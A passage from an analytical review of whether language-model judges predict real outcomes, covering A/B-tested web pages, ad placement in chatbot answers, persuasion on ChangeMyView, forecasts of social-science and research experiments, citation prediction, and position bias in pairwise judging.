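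## Do verdicts on ads and arguments predict what moves people?

Ads and arguments are meant to change what people think or do, so experiments can test whether they work. The four views imply different results. If model judges are about as good as people, they should forecast the outcomes of these experiments about as well as people do, though marketers and political professionals have often done no better than chance. If judges reward polish, they should favor smooth, conventional work that fails. If their main problem is a lack of training on human choices, judges with that training should succeed where off-the-shelf ones don't. And if there is no single standard, a judge could match people's opinion of an ad and still mispredict its effect.

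### Picking the winning web page

Dooskin's study compares a model's verdicts on web pages directly with visitors' behaviour, using 330 A/B tests from the case library of an agency that helps websites sell more. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells this kind of prediction, so the study's unfavourable results are easier to trust than its favourable one. For each test, Gemini 3 Flash compared screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times, with the image order balanced across the votes. The new version had won about 76% of the tests in the library, so kappa is a fairer measure than accuracy.

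Over all 330 tests, the judge's kappa was 0.141 (95% range 0.034 to 0.248), a little better than chance. On the 150 tests with a statistically significant result, its kappa was 0.108 (95% range −0.049 to 0.264), which chance could explain. If each version had won half the tests, a kappa of 0.108 would mean the judge picked the winner about 55% of the time.

On the 159 tests that both models judged, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the cheaper Flash, with a kappa of 0.178 against 0.214. Rewriting the prompt did not help either, and a rule based on which kinds of change had usually won before did worse than the judge, with a kappa of 0.015. Dooskin concludes that a page's appearance doesn't contain enough information to predict which version will win. That is plausible, since a purchase also depends on the price, the product and what brought the visitor to the site.

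The favourable result comes from letting the judge abstain when its confidence is low. Dooskin measured confidence by the vote margin, the difference between the two versions' votes divided by the total. With 20 votes, a margin of at least 0.6 means a split of at least 16 to 4. The table shows the results when the judge gave a verdict only at or above a given margin.

| Margin required | Share of tests judged | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests | 95% range, significant tests |
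|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 | 0.108 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 | 0.311 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 | 0.267 | −0.05 to 0.56 |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.268 | 0.165 | −0.15 to 0.49 |

Of the four thresholds Dooskin tried, only a margin of 0.6 gave a range above zero on the significant tests, which is weak evidence that the judge can predict results. If votes were a good measure of confidence, unanimous verdicts should also have been the most accurate. They weren't, but the ranges are wide enough that this could be chance.

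Dooskin then checked the idea on 109 further tests, the held-out batch described earlier, having decided in advance to accept only unanimous verdicts. Those verdicts had a kappa of 0.349 on the tests used to develop the rule, but the 33 unanimous verdicts in the new batch had a kappa of −0.10. Dooskin calls this result inconclusive, because a reliable check needed about 140 unanimous verdicts and this one had at best a 59% chance of detecting a true kappa of 0.30. That is fair, but the abstaining judge still has no successful test on new data.

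In one of the confident mistakes, all 36 votes from two panels went to an interactive sign-up page that drew visitors in gradually, but the plain sign-up form won by a significant margin. Dooskin attributes such errors to the same folk wisdom about web design. The 15 experts who took Dooskin's test, all with at least two years' experience of A/B testing, did no better. They judged 50 tests, of which each version had won half, and were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, and the answers they felt confident about were right 49.3% of the time.

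The model meets the first view's standard because it forecasts at least as well as experts do. That standard is worthless when the experts are guessing, so a company that replaced their forecasts with the model's would save money but would still need to run the A/B test.

Models can predict some behaviour, despite the web-page results. Claude Opus 5.5, without special training, picked the more-clicked of two Upworthy headlines 72% of the time. The pairs had clear winners, and readers decided whether to click after seeing little more than the headline and an image. A change to one part of a web page may have a much weaker influence on whether someone eventually buys.

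### What people say about ads

Two larger studies of advertising compare models' verdicts with human opinions. They can show whether a model shares people's taste in ads, but neither measured sales or clicks.

*LLMAdBench* tests where an ad should go in a chatbot's answer. It matches each of 258 conversations with an ad and places the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The answer and the ad's message stay the same, and the ad's wording changes only slightly to fit each position. People compared every pair of positions on six questions, once with the ad marked as sponsored and once without, giving 18,576 judgments. Eight off-the-shelf model judges then predicted whether a person had chosen version A, version B or a tie.

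| Judge | Accuracy, ad marked as sponsored | Accuracy, ad unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Eight off-the-shelf judges, lowest to highest | 44.0–48.1% | 46.2–50.3% |
| Qwen3 8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 8B after training on people's choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Each off-the-shelf judge beat guessing but did worse than the trained model, as the third view predicts. The trained model beat the best of them by only 2.4 points for marked ads and 5.4 points for unmarked ones.

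It is hard to tell how bad 50% is. When the makers split the data randomly in half, the average preferences for the four positions were almost identical in both halves, with a reliability of at least 0.95 on every question. The averages are therefore stable, but people could still disagree about individual pairs. The makers say these figures do not set a limit on a judge's accuracy. The trained model shows only that a judge can reach at least 56% on unmarked ads.

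The judges' inconsistency is a clearer problem. When the makers swapped versions A and B, a consistent judge should have switched its answer too. The most consistent judge failed to switch in 24% of comparisons, and the average judge failed in 31%. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another, with an average kappa of about 0.40 for marked ads and 0.38 for unmarked ones.

The judges' average preferences also failed to match people's. An extended Bradley–Terry model gave each ad position a share of overall preference, with the four shares adding up to 1. When ads weren't marked as sponsored, people liked the late position best (0.352, against 0.281 for the end). When ads were marked, people preferred the end (0.364, against 0.252 for late). Seven of the eight judges put the end first in both conditions. For marked ads, the end's share was 0.846 with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. Leaving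 ties aside, Claude favoured the end over a typical other position by about 16 to 1, while people favoured it by about 1.7 to 1.

Even a judge that matched people's overall preference could mislead an advertiser. When the ad was unmarked, people liked the late position best but, asked a hypothetical question about clicking, said they would be more likely to click an ad at the end (0.325, against 0.199 for late). Real clicks were not measured. The benchmark also compares the same ad in different positions, so it provides little evidence about whether a judge can tell a good ad from a bad one.

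Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work at the company Springboards.ai, compared human and model verdicts on advertising ideas in *Creativity Benchmark*. Sixteen language models wrote short insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands. Then 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy made 11,012 comparisons between pairs of ideas, without knowing which models had written them. Three model judges compared the same pairs under three prompts. One rewarded clear strategy, one rewarded surprise, and one came from the EQ-Bench writing leaderboard. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

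The table shows the Spearman correlations between the judges' rankings of the 16 models and the practitioners' ranking. Each range covers the three prompts.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.24–0.48 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.24–0.32 |
| Wild ideas | 0.60–0.63 | 0.41–0.57 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Insights | 0.31–0.33 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.04–0.14 |

Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace expert review and are a coarse filter at best. The judges did show preferences, but these differed from the practitioners'. For example, the judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the practitioners ranked it near the middle.

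But the practitioners barely distinguished the models, so their ranking was an unreliable standard for the judges. The best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. Within a single task, the gap between the best and worst models rarely exceeded 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the votes were spread evenly, each task had about 3,700, and with that many, 16 equally good models would show a gap of about 0.3 by chance. A second panel of practitioners might therefore have struggled to reproduce the first panel's ranking for a task. This makes the low correlations only weak evidence that the judges had poor taste. They are stronger evidence that such small differences are a poor basis for choosing a model for advertising work.

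The three judges also date from 2024 and 2025. Even if a judge matched the practitioners perfectly, we would still need evidence that the practitioners' favourite ideas sell more.

### Arguments that changed someone's mind

ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, provides something closer to a record of whether arguments change minds. Users post an opinion with their reasons, and others try to change their minds. The original poster marks a reply that succeeds with a delta (Δ). Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, matched 3,016 replies that had directly earned a delta with 3,016 replies to the same posts that had not.

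Eight models read each reply separately. In the main test, the prompt told the model to play the original poster and decide whether the reply had changed its view. Agreement with the real posters was low, with kappas from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half the replies had succeeded, this means GPT-4o mini was right 54% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 59% of the time.

Some of the models accepted far too many arguments and others rejected too many. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones. When the prompt asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, those figures fell to 24% and 17%. It was no better at telling the two kinds apart, so its yes-or-no answer depended more on the prompt than on the argument.

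Asking which of two replies was more persuasive would have avoided this problem, because a general tendency to say yes can't favour either reply. Chen, Chen and Li did not run that test. A standard formula from signal detection gives a rough idea of the result. If a model accepts a share $h$ of successful replies and a share $f$ of unsuccessful ones, its chance of picking the successful reply from a pair is

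$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. For Gemini's 84% and 75%, the answer is about 59%. The formula assumes that all the posters were equally hard to persuade. A direct comparison could do better because both replies answer the same post, but the gain would have to be large to make Gemini a good judge.

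The labels also limit how well any judge could do, because each one records a single person's reaction. Suppose one reply would persuade 30% of the people who hold the poster's view and another would persuade 20%. A pair enters the data only if exactly one reply succeeded. The probability that only the better reply succeeds is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that only the weaker one does is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A judge that always picked the more persuasive reply would therefore match the label on 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63% of such pairs, a kappa of only 0.26.

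The failure labels are noisy too, because a first reply counts as unsuccessful even if the poster changed their mind later in the conversation. The successes range from small concessions to complete reversals. Chen, Chen and Li did not ask other people to predict the deltas, so a kappa of 0.178 could be close to what a typical human would score.

But noise can't easily explain why people and models responded to different features. Chen, Chen and Li estimated how nine features of the posts and replies were related to success. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with persuasion, and one below 1 means it was associated with failure.

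| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, real posters | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that the post did not use | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Lists and similar formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

People were more likely to change their minds after a reply that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Random errors in the labels would push the human figure towards 1, but they wouldn't make people and models favour opposite kinds of reply. The measure counts new words, which aren't always new ideas, but the result still fits the critics' claim that model judges undervalue the unfamiliar.

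The evidence is weaker for another part of the critics' case. Chen, Chen and Li describe the models as more responsive to formatting, but the odds ratios for models and people are almost the same. The human ratio narrowly missed statistical significance, and the model ratio, which pools answers from eight models, reached it.

They also report that the models underrated emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of real posters and 24% of the models on average. Only about 60 replies (roughly 1%) were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. There is slightly better evidence that models overrate signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility, which made up 15% of the total, persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of the models.

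Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument for it. Anthropic also had models rate the arguments, but their scores did not correlate well with the human results. Those models were much weaker than today's, but GPT-5.5's result on ChangeMyView suggests that better models still have this problem.

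### Forecasting the average effect of a message

Models have done much better at predicting the results of social science experiments. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 476 treatment effects, or differences in people's answers caused by a message or some other change.

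Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical people, along with an experiment's text and questions, and asked how those people would answer rather than which message was better. If the simulated people who read a message gave an average answer of 4.6 and those who had not read it gave 4.2, the predicted effect was 0.4. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data.

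Ashokkumar and colleagues later published an expanded version in *Nature*, called *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. Its main archive covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and the correlation between predictions and results remained strong. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary on the paper by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. That may not matter to an advertiser choosing between two messages, but it matters a lot to one deciding whether either message is worth its cost. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

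Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found similar results in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, which tested forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

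In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) studied experiments on real behaviour rather than surveys. Their system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics research with 78% accuracy, but it did worse on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. As with the A/B tests, how impressive 78% is depends on how often the most common outcome occurred. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of some of these experiments.

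Models are worse at predicting when one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer*, a study of interviews run by language models, describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of human participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference a message makes. An interaction occurs when, for instance, a message works on younger people but not on older ones, which advertisers and campaigners often need to know.

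### Why picking the better message is harder

A model can predict average effects well and still be unable to tell which of two similar messages will work better. In the invented example below, three experiments each test two messages, and the figures are percentage-point changes in support.

| Experiment | Message A, real effect | Message B, real effect | Message A, predicted | Message B, predicted |
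|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known policy | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Familiar policy | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Abortion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between the six predictions and the six real effects is 0.90, yet the model picks the wrong message every time. It correctly predicts that opinions about a little-known policy are easier to change than opinions about abortion, and this difference accounts for most of the variation. The archive of 70 experiments also mixes topics and questions, so part of the high correlation there could come from predicting such differences.

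Some evidence from the same project supports this. The *Nature* paper also covers 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many treatments against the same outcome. Knowing which topics are hard helps less when all the treatments address the same topic. Correlations in the megastudies were lower than in the main archive, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Chance also affects close contests more. Suppose a poll shows one message to 1,000 people and another to 1,000 others, and about half of each group supports the policy. If the first message is truly better by one percentage point, it will come out ahead in only about 67% of such polls, so even a perfect judge would seem wrong about a third of the time. A message that is five points better than no message will come out ahead in about 99% of polls, so the same judge would almost never seem wrong.

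An average effect also smooths out individual reactions, while a delta on ChangeMyView depends on one person's beliefs and mood and on what else they had read that day. Equally capable models could therefore produce both the correlation of 0.85 and the kappa of 0.178.

Asking a model to simulate an audience may also work better than asking for its opinion. The ChangeMyView test had models play the poster, but the prompts contained no information about the poster beyond the post. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same pairs of messages, so it's unclear how much the choice matters.

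### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would have models predict the winners of randomised experiments that compared two messages for the same product or cause under the same conditions. The experiments should have ended after the models' training cutoff, and the sample should include every eligible experiment, because in a collection of success stories the new version usually wins. The outcome should be a purchase, a click or a change of opinion that lasts at least a few weeks. Repeating some of the experiments would show how often the same message wins again, and therefore how accurate any judge could be.

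Each pair should then go to an off-the-shelf judge in both orders, a simulated audience, a judge trained on earlier results, a panel of experts and a simple rule such as choosing the longer message. If the off-the-shelf judge matched the trained one, the case for training on human choices would be much weaker. If it did no better than the simple rule, there would be little reason to use it. The experts' results would show whether matching human forecasters is a useful standard for this kind of work.

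The test would need about 780 pairs with clear winners to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 55% of the time from one that guesses. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, about 200 pairs would be enough. Dooskin had 150 significant tests and plans a further study with about 300 past tests from a shopping platform. If the judge is unanimous on 30% of them, as before, the study will yield about 90 unanimous verdicts, fewer than the 140 needed.

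Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge is useful. Choosing an ad with a 1.9% click rate over one with a 2.0% rate loses 5% of the possible clicks, while choosing one with a 1.0% rate loses half. The results should therefore include how many more clicks or sales an advertiser would have gained by following each judge than by choosing at random. Meta's live test of AdLlama measured this kind of gain for a trained judge, but no comparable live test exists for an off-the-shelf one.

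## Do verdicts on ideas match experts and later results?

A research idea may take months to test, whereas an advertiser can find out within days whether an ad gets clicks. Researchers also have many more ideas than they can try, so a judge that picked the promising ones in advance would be very useful. But a fluent, detailed and well-organised proposal can still describe something that doesn't work. Most studies compare judges' verdicts with experts' opinions of a proposal, and only a few compare them with the results of trying the idea.

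### Agreement with experts about proposals

In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written research proposals. Each AI system received the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by a real study and had to propose a new method. The researchers compared two proposals at a time on five qualities. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather spend their own time and resources on.

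Fourteen off-the-shelf judges then predicted the researchers' choices. The table shows how often they agreed, with half credit for some ties.

| Quality | Guessing | Weakest judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Novelty | 51.3% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| Significance | 51.9% | 56.3% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 51.1% | 58.8% | 69.3% |

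Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on overall quality, at 72.56%, while most of the other judges scored between 62% and 66%. The judges did worst on feasibility, where only three of the 14 scored above 60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble spotting ideas that sound plausible but rest on weak methods.

The experts agreed almost as well on feasibility (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59) as on overall quality (0.61), so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low feasibility scores. They called more ties on feasibility (18%) than on overall quality (11%), but if Gemini always picked a winner, the extra ties account for only about two of the eight points between its feasibility and overall quality scores.

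A preference for long proposals doesn't explain it either. When two systems were about equally strong, the judges chose the longer proposal as more feasible 51% of the time, compared with 56% for the experts. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer proposal slightly more often than the experts did (59% against 56%). All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

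### How ties change the comparison

Experts often disagree about ideas, as they did about the product ideas that Hirota and colleagues studied. In Ideation Arena, two experts who saw the same pair of ideas agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The best judge's 72.56% looks better than human, but ties may be counted differently in the two figures.

A judge got full credit for giving the same verdict as the expert, and half credit if one of them called a tie and the other picked a winner. This rule reproduces the published score for guessing. Experts chose the first proposal 44.4% of the time, chose the second 45.0% of the time and called a tie 10.6% of the time. Random verdicts in the same proportions would score

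$$0.444^2 + 0.450^2 + 0.106^2 + 0.106 \times 0.894 = 0.506$$

The first three terms are the chances of matching verdicts. The last term is half the chance that exactly one of the two verdicts is a tie.

Chen and colleagues say that an expert's tie counted as half a vote for each side, but not how two experts' verdicts became an agreement score. The method can change the score a lot. Suppose two experts compare 100 pairs. They pick the same winner 57 times and opposite winners 23 times, and in the other 20 cases one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Their agreement is 57% if those 20 cases count as disagreements, 67% if each counts as half an agreement, and 71% if they are left out.

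| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only identical verdicts count | 57% |
| A tie against a winner earns half credit | 67% |
| Pairs with a tie are left out | 71% |

The experts' alpha of 0.61 suggests that they agreed far more than 56.8% of the time. If ties were as common on the repeated pairs as in the whole collection, an alpha that high would require at least 77% agreement under the half-credit rule. The best judge would then be worse than a second expert. The published figures therefore show that the judges beat guessing, but comparing them with another expert would require scoring the experts by the same rule on the same pairs.

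### Ideas that lost their lead

A judge that matched experts' ratings perfectly could still choose the wrong ideas. In a study by Si and colleagues, 43 researchers carried out ideas from human experts or an AI. The AI ideas' average overall score fell from 5.38 out of 10 before they were carried out to 3.41 afterward, while the human ideas' score fell from 4.60 to 3.97. A judge that reproduced the experts' first ratings would have put the AI ideas 0.79 points ahead, but the human ideas scored higher after they were carried out.

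The reviewers' comments help explain what went wrong. First-round reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Second-round reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs, both of which first-round reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

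Six of the AI ideas also called for people to assess the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The plan to recruit native speakers had been a major reason for one idea's high excitement score. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the findings.

Early scores also predicted later scores poorly for individual ideas. Most correlations between the two rounds were weak, and the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting in the first round tended to excite them less than the other AI ideas in the second.

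The study covered only ideas about ways of prompting language models, and its AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. People also spent less time on the AI ideas than on the human ones, an average of 94 hours against 113, which could have hurt the AI ideas' results. But reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

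A smaller study, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), tested more directly whether a judge would prefer a well-presented idea to a tested one. It paired the version of each idea that its authors had carried out with a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the final texts preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Some of those ten verdicts may have been right, since the rewrites might have worked better, but the judge could not tell from the text.

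### Finished papers and grant proposals

A finished paper should be easier to judge than a proposal because it includes results. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The conference had rejected a third of them, accepted a third as posters and chosen a third for talks, a higher honour. Each model gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones but, unlike the human reviewers, none scored the talks significantly above the posters.

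Based on the study's published test statistics, a randomly chosen accepted paper would score higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude, 69% with Gemini and 92% with the average human score, counting ties as half. These rough estimates assume that the tests covered 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers. The study lists twice as many, but the smaller numbers fit its significance levels much better.

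The human reviewers had an advantage because the conference used their scores to make its decisions. Their scores were also averages over several people, while each model gave one score per paper. The models' failure to pick out the talks is therefore weaker evidence against them than it seems. Complaints about missing comparisons with other methods were more common in the models' written reviews, while complaints about computing costs were more common in the human ones.

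Models have matched experts less well on grant proposals. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested medium-sized open models on 142 public applications for Swedish medical research fellowships from 1994. A funder could run these models on its own computers to keep proposals confidential. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it read only the titles and summaries, and was about 56% of the correlation between reviewers.

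The models were at a disadvantage because the experts scored applicants partly on competence, but the text the models read left out personal information. The experts' scores are also a questionable standard. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that women in this competition had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores, so a judge that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias.

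A weak judge can still save some work if people check its rejections. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, has a model score its grant proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick look. It rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts agree that it is weak. This has slightly reduced the number of full reviews.

### Predicting citations

A judge can learn from what happened to research after publication instead of copying reviewers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called SciJudge to predict which of two papers would get more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from papers published up to 2024, matching each pair by field and date. They gave the judge only titles, abstracts and publication dates. They tested each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge chose the right paper whichever was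 listed first, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| Test | Qwen3 30B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training papers | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores, ICLR papers | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The 2025 result is the most convincing because those papers appeared after the period the training pairs covered. Tong and colleagues also found gains when they compared papers linked to the same researcher, so the judge did not succeed just by recognising famous names.

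Training on citations brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a leading general one, but not clearly beyond it. GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% on the first test, within about one point of the trained model. With 1,000 pairs, that difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was ahead on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). These results support trained judges less strongly than the headline results, where training on clicks gave a lead of more than ten points.

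SciJudge's accuracy is also weak evidence that it can judge untested ideas. Abstracts usually describe what the researchers found, so the judge is rating finished research. Citations also measure attention, and a popular topic can attract them even if the work isn't especially good. Tong and colleagues later used a version of SciJudge to train a model that proposes ideas, and other model judges preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model. Nobody carried out those ideas, or the ones behind the gains of up to 32 points in "predicted impact" reported in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*.

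### Forecasting which research idea wins

Papers about AI methods often test several methods on the same benchmarks, so they provide ideas with known results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from the same paper, removed the results from the descriptions, and had GPT-4.1 predict which method did better on more benchmarks. They trained the model on 6,000 pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method had appeared after its general training data ended.

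The trained system was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without this training scored about 52%, and other general models did little better. Wen and colleagues call that no better than guessing, but here too a judge had to give the right answer in both orders. A score of 52% could therefore mean that the model had no skill, or that it had some but often changed its answer when the order changed.

The trained system also did better than human experts on a harder set of 45 pairs, getting 64.4% right while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so it could be due to chance. But like the execution study, the experts' result suggests that specialists have trouble predicting which ideas will work.

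Wen and colleagues then tried the system on unpublished ideas from the project that led to the execution study. The system had to predict whether each idea had beaten a standard method, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always giving the more common answer might also do well, but the share of ideas that beat the standard method isn't reported.

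In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model (8 billion parameters) on pairs of competing methods from public leaderboards. It picked the winner 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main test set was not limited to recent work, so either model could have seen some of the results during its general training. The methods in a pair could also come from different papers, so differences in set-up may have decided the winner.

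### Forecasting single experiments

Models from late 2026 can make useful forecasts about narrower questions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to existing programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds in photos. Five models read each change and its code and predicted the program's new score. The researchers then compared these predictions with the real scores for 269 changes.

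Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the real effects. GPT-6 Astra got the direction right 76% of the time, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, 69%. All five models underestimated large effects, whereas GPT-4 had overestimated effects in the social science experiments.

The 82% probably overstates how well Opus 5.5 would choose among a researcher's own ideas. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues had asked for changes that would lower the score, and some of those may have been easy to recognise. A researcher normally chooses among ideas that are all meant to help. The correlation also varied widely by task, at 0.97 for detecting toxic comments but 0.62 for dog breeds.

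Language models forecast the results of experiments much better when they are given records of earlier ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 results from nine set-ups for training or running AI models. In five of them, they asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of new changes. The average Spearman correlation between its rankings and the real ones was 0.51 when it relied on general knowledge and 0.77 when the prompt included results from the same set-up. When they repeated the test with 13 models in one set-up, the weakest model given records did better than the strongest model without them.

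Records of past results clearly help a judge, which supports part of the case for training judges on real outcomes. But Wang and colleagues put the records in the prompt and did not retrain the model. An off-the-shelf judge may therefore need past results more than special training, at least where hundreds of similar experiments exist.

Opus 5 also did more than look up similar cases. One change involved a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The program already used Muon, and the change made it worse. A simple statistical method had predicted an improvement because similar changes had helped elsewhere. Opus 5 predicted the size of the decline almost exactly, even without records.

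### Testing judges on ideas nobody has tried

The best test would have judges score ideas that researchers carry out only after the judges' training data ends. The organisers would record the judges' forecasts before the work starts and choose at random which ideas to carry out. If they carried out only the ideas that a judge scored highly, they would never find out which good ones it had rejected.

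As with ads, the comparison should include a trained judge, experts and simple rules. For ideas, one off-the-shelf judge should also be given records of past results. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, gives two examples of simple rules: predict the last score again, or predict the best score so far.

Cost is the main obstacle. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and each idea took about 103 hours, so the pay came to roughly $2,660 per idea. Distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from chance would take 200 or so pairs. With two new ideas in each pair, that would cost over a million dollars, not counting computing and reviewing.

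AI agents can now carry out many machine learning experiments far more cheaply, and the choice of agent may not matter much. When Bansal and colleagues had two models write the code for the same 66 ideas, the results were nearly the same for 58. This makes a large test practical for ideas that involve small changes to AI programs. Such a test would show much less about ideas in medicine or physics, where people still have to do the laboratory work.

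A judge that agreed with experts but failed to predict results could still help an applicant guess how reviewers will react, though a laboratory shouldn't use it to decide what to try. If a judge predicted results better than the experts did, agreement with experts would be the wrong way to choose a judge.

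## How much does presentation order change the verdict?

Many judges choose partly by position, so a test needs to count a judge as right only if it gives the same answer whichever option comes first. Some tests of research ideas did this. Researchers disagree about how serious the bias is. Ogata, who tested a judge on video editing, calls it unreliable for that task because of severe position bias. Others consider the bias a minor problem that largely disappears when the judge reads each pair in both orders.

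### The swap test

The swap test shows a judge each pair of texts twice, once in each order. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use two measures. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same text both times. Primacy is the share of the remaining pairs on which the judge picks whichever text comes first. On those pairs, a primacy of 1 means the judge always picks the first text, 0 means it always picks the second, and 0.5 means it favors neither position overall.

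Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories by two systems, X and Y, seeing each pair in both orders. In 60 pairs it picks the same story both times, choosing X's story in 24 and Y's in 36. In the other 40 its choice depends on position. It picks whichever story comes first in 36 of them and whichever comes second in 4. Its consistency is 60% and its primacy is 0.9 (36 of 40).

If a researcher always puts X first, X wins 24 + 36 = 60 pairs. If Y always comes first, X wins 24 + 4 = 28. Order alone can therefore make X look clearly better or much worse than Y. X wins 44% of pairs on average across both orders.

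Norman and colleagues measure something slightly different: how far the first position's share of all verdicts is from one half. If a judge is inconsistent on a share $f$ of pairs and has primacy $p$, this net bias is

$$f \times |p - 0.5|$$

The net bias in the example is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A judge that flipped just as often but had a primacy of 0.5 would have a net bias of zero, so a low net bias doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable. On the MT-Bench chatbot answers, the net bias of 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with the newer GPT-5.4 at 0.083.

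### How often verdicts flip

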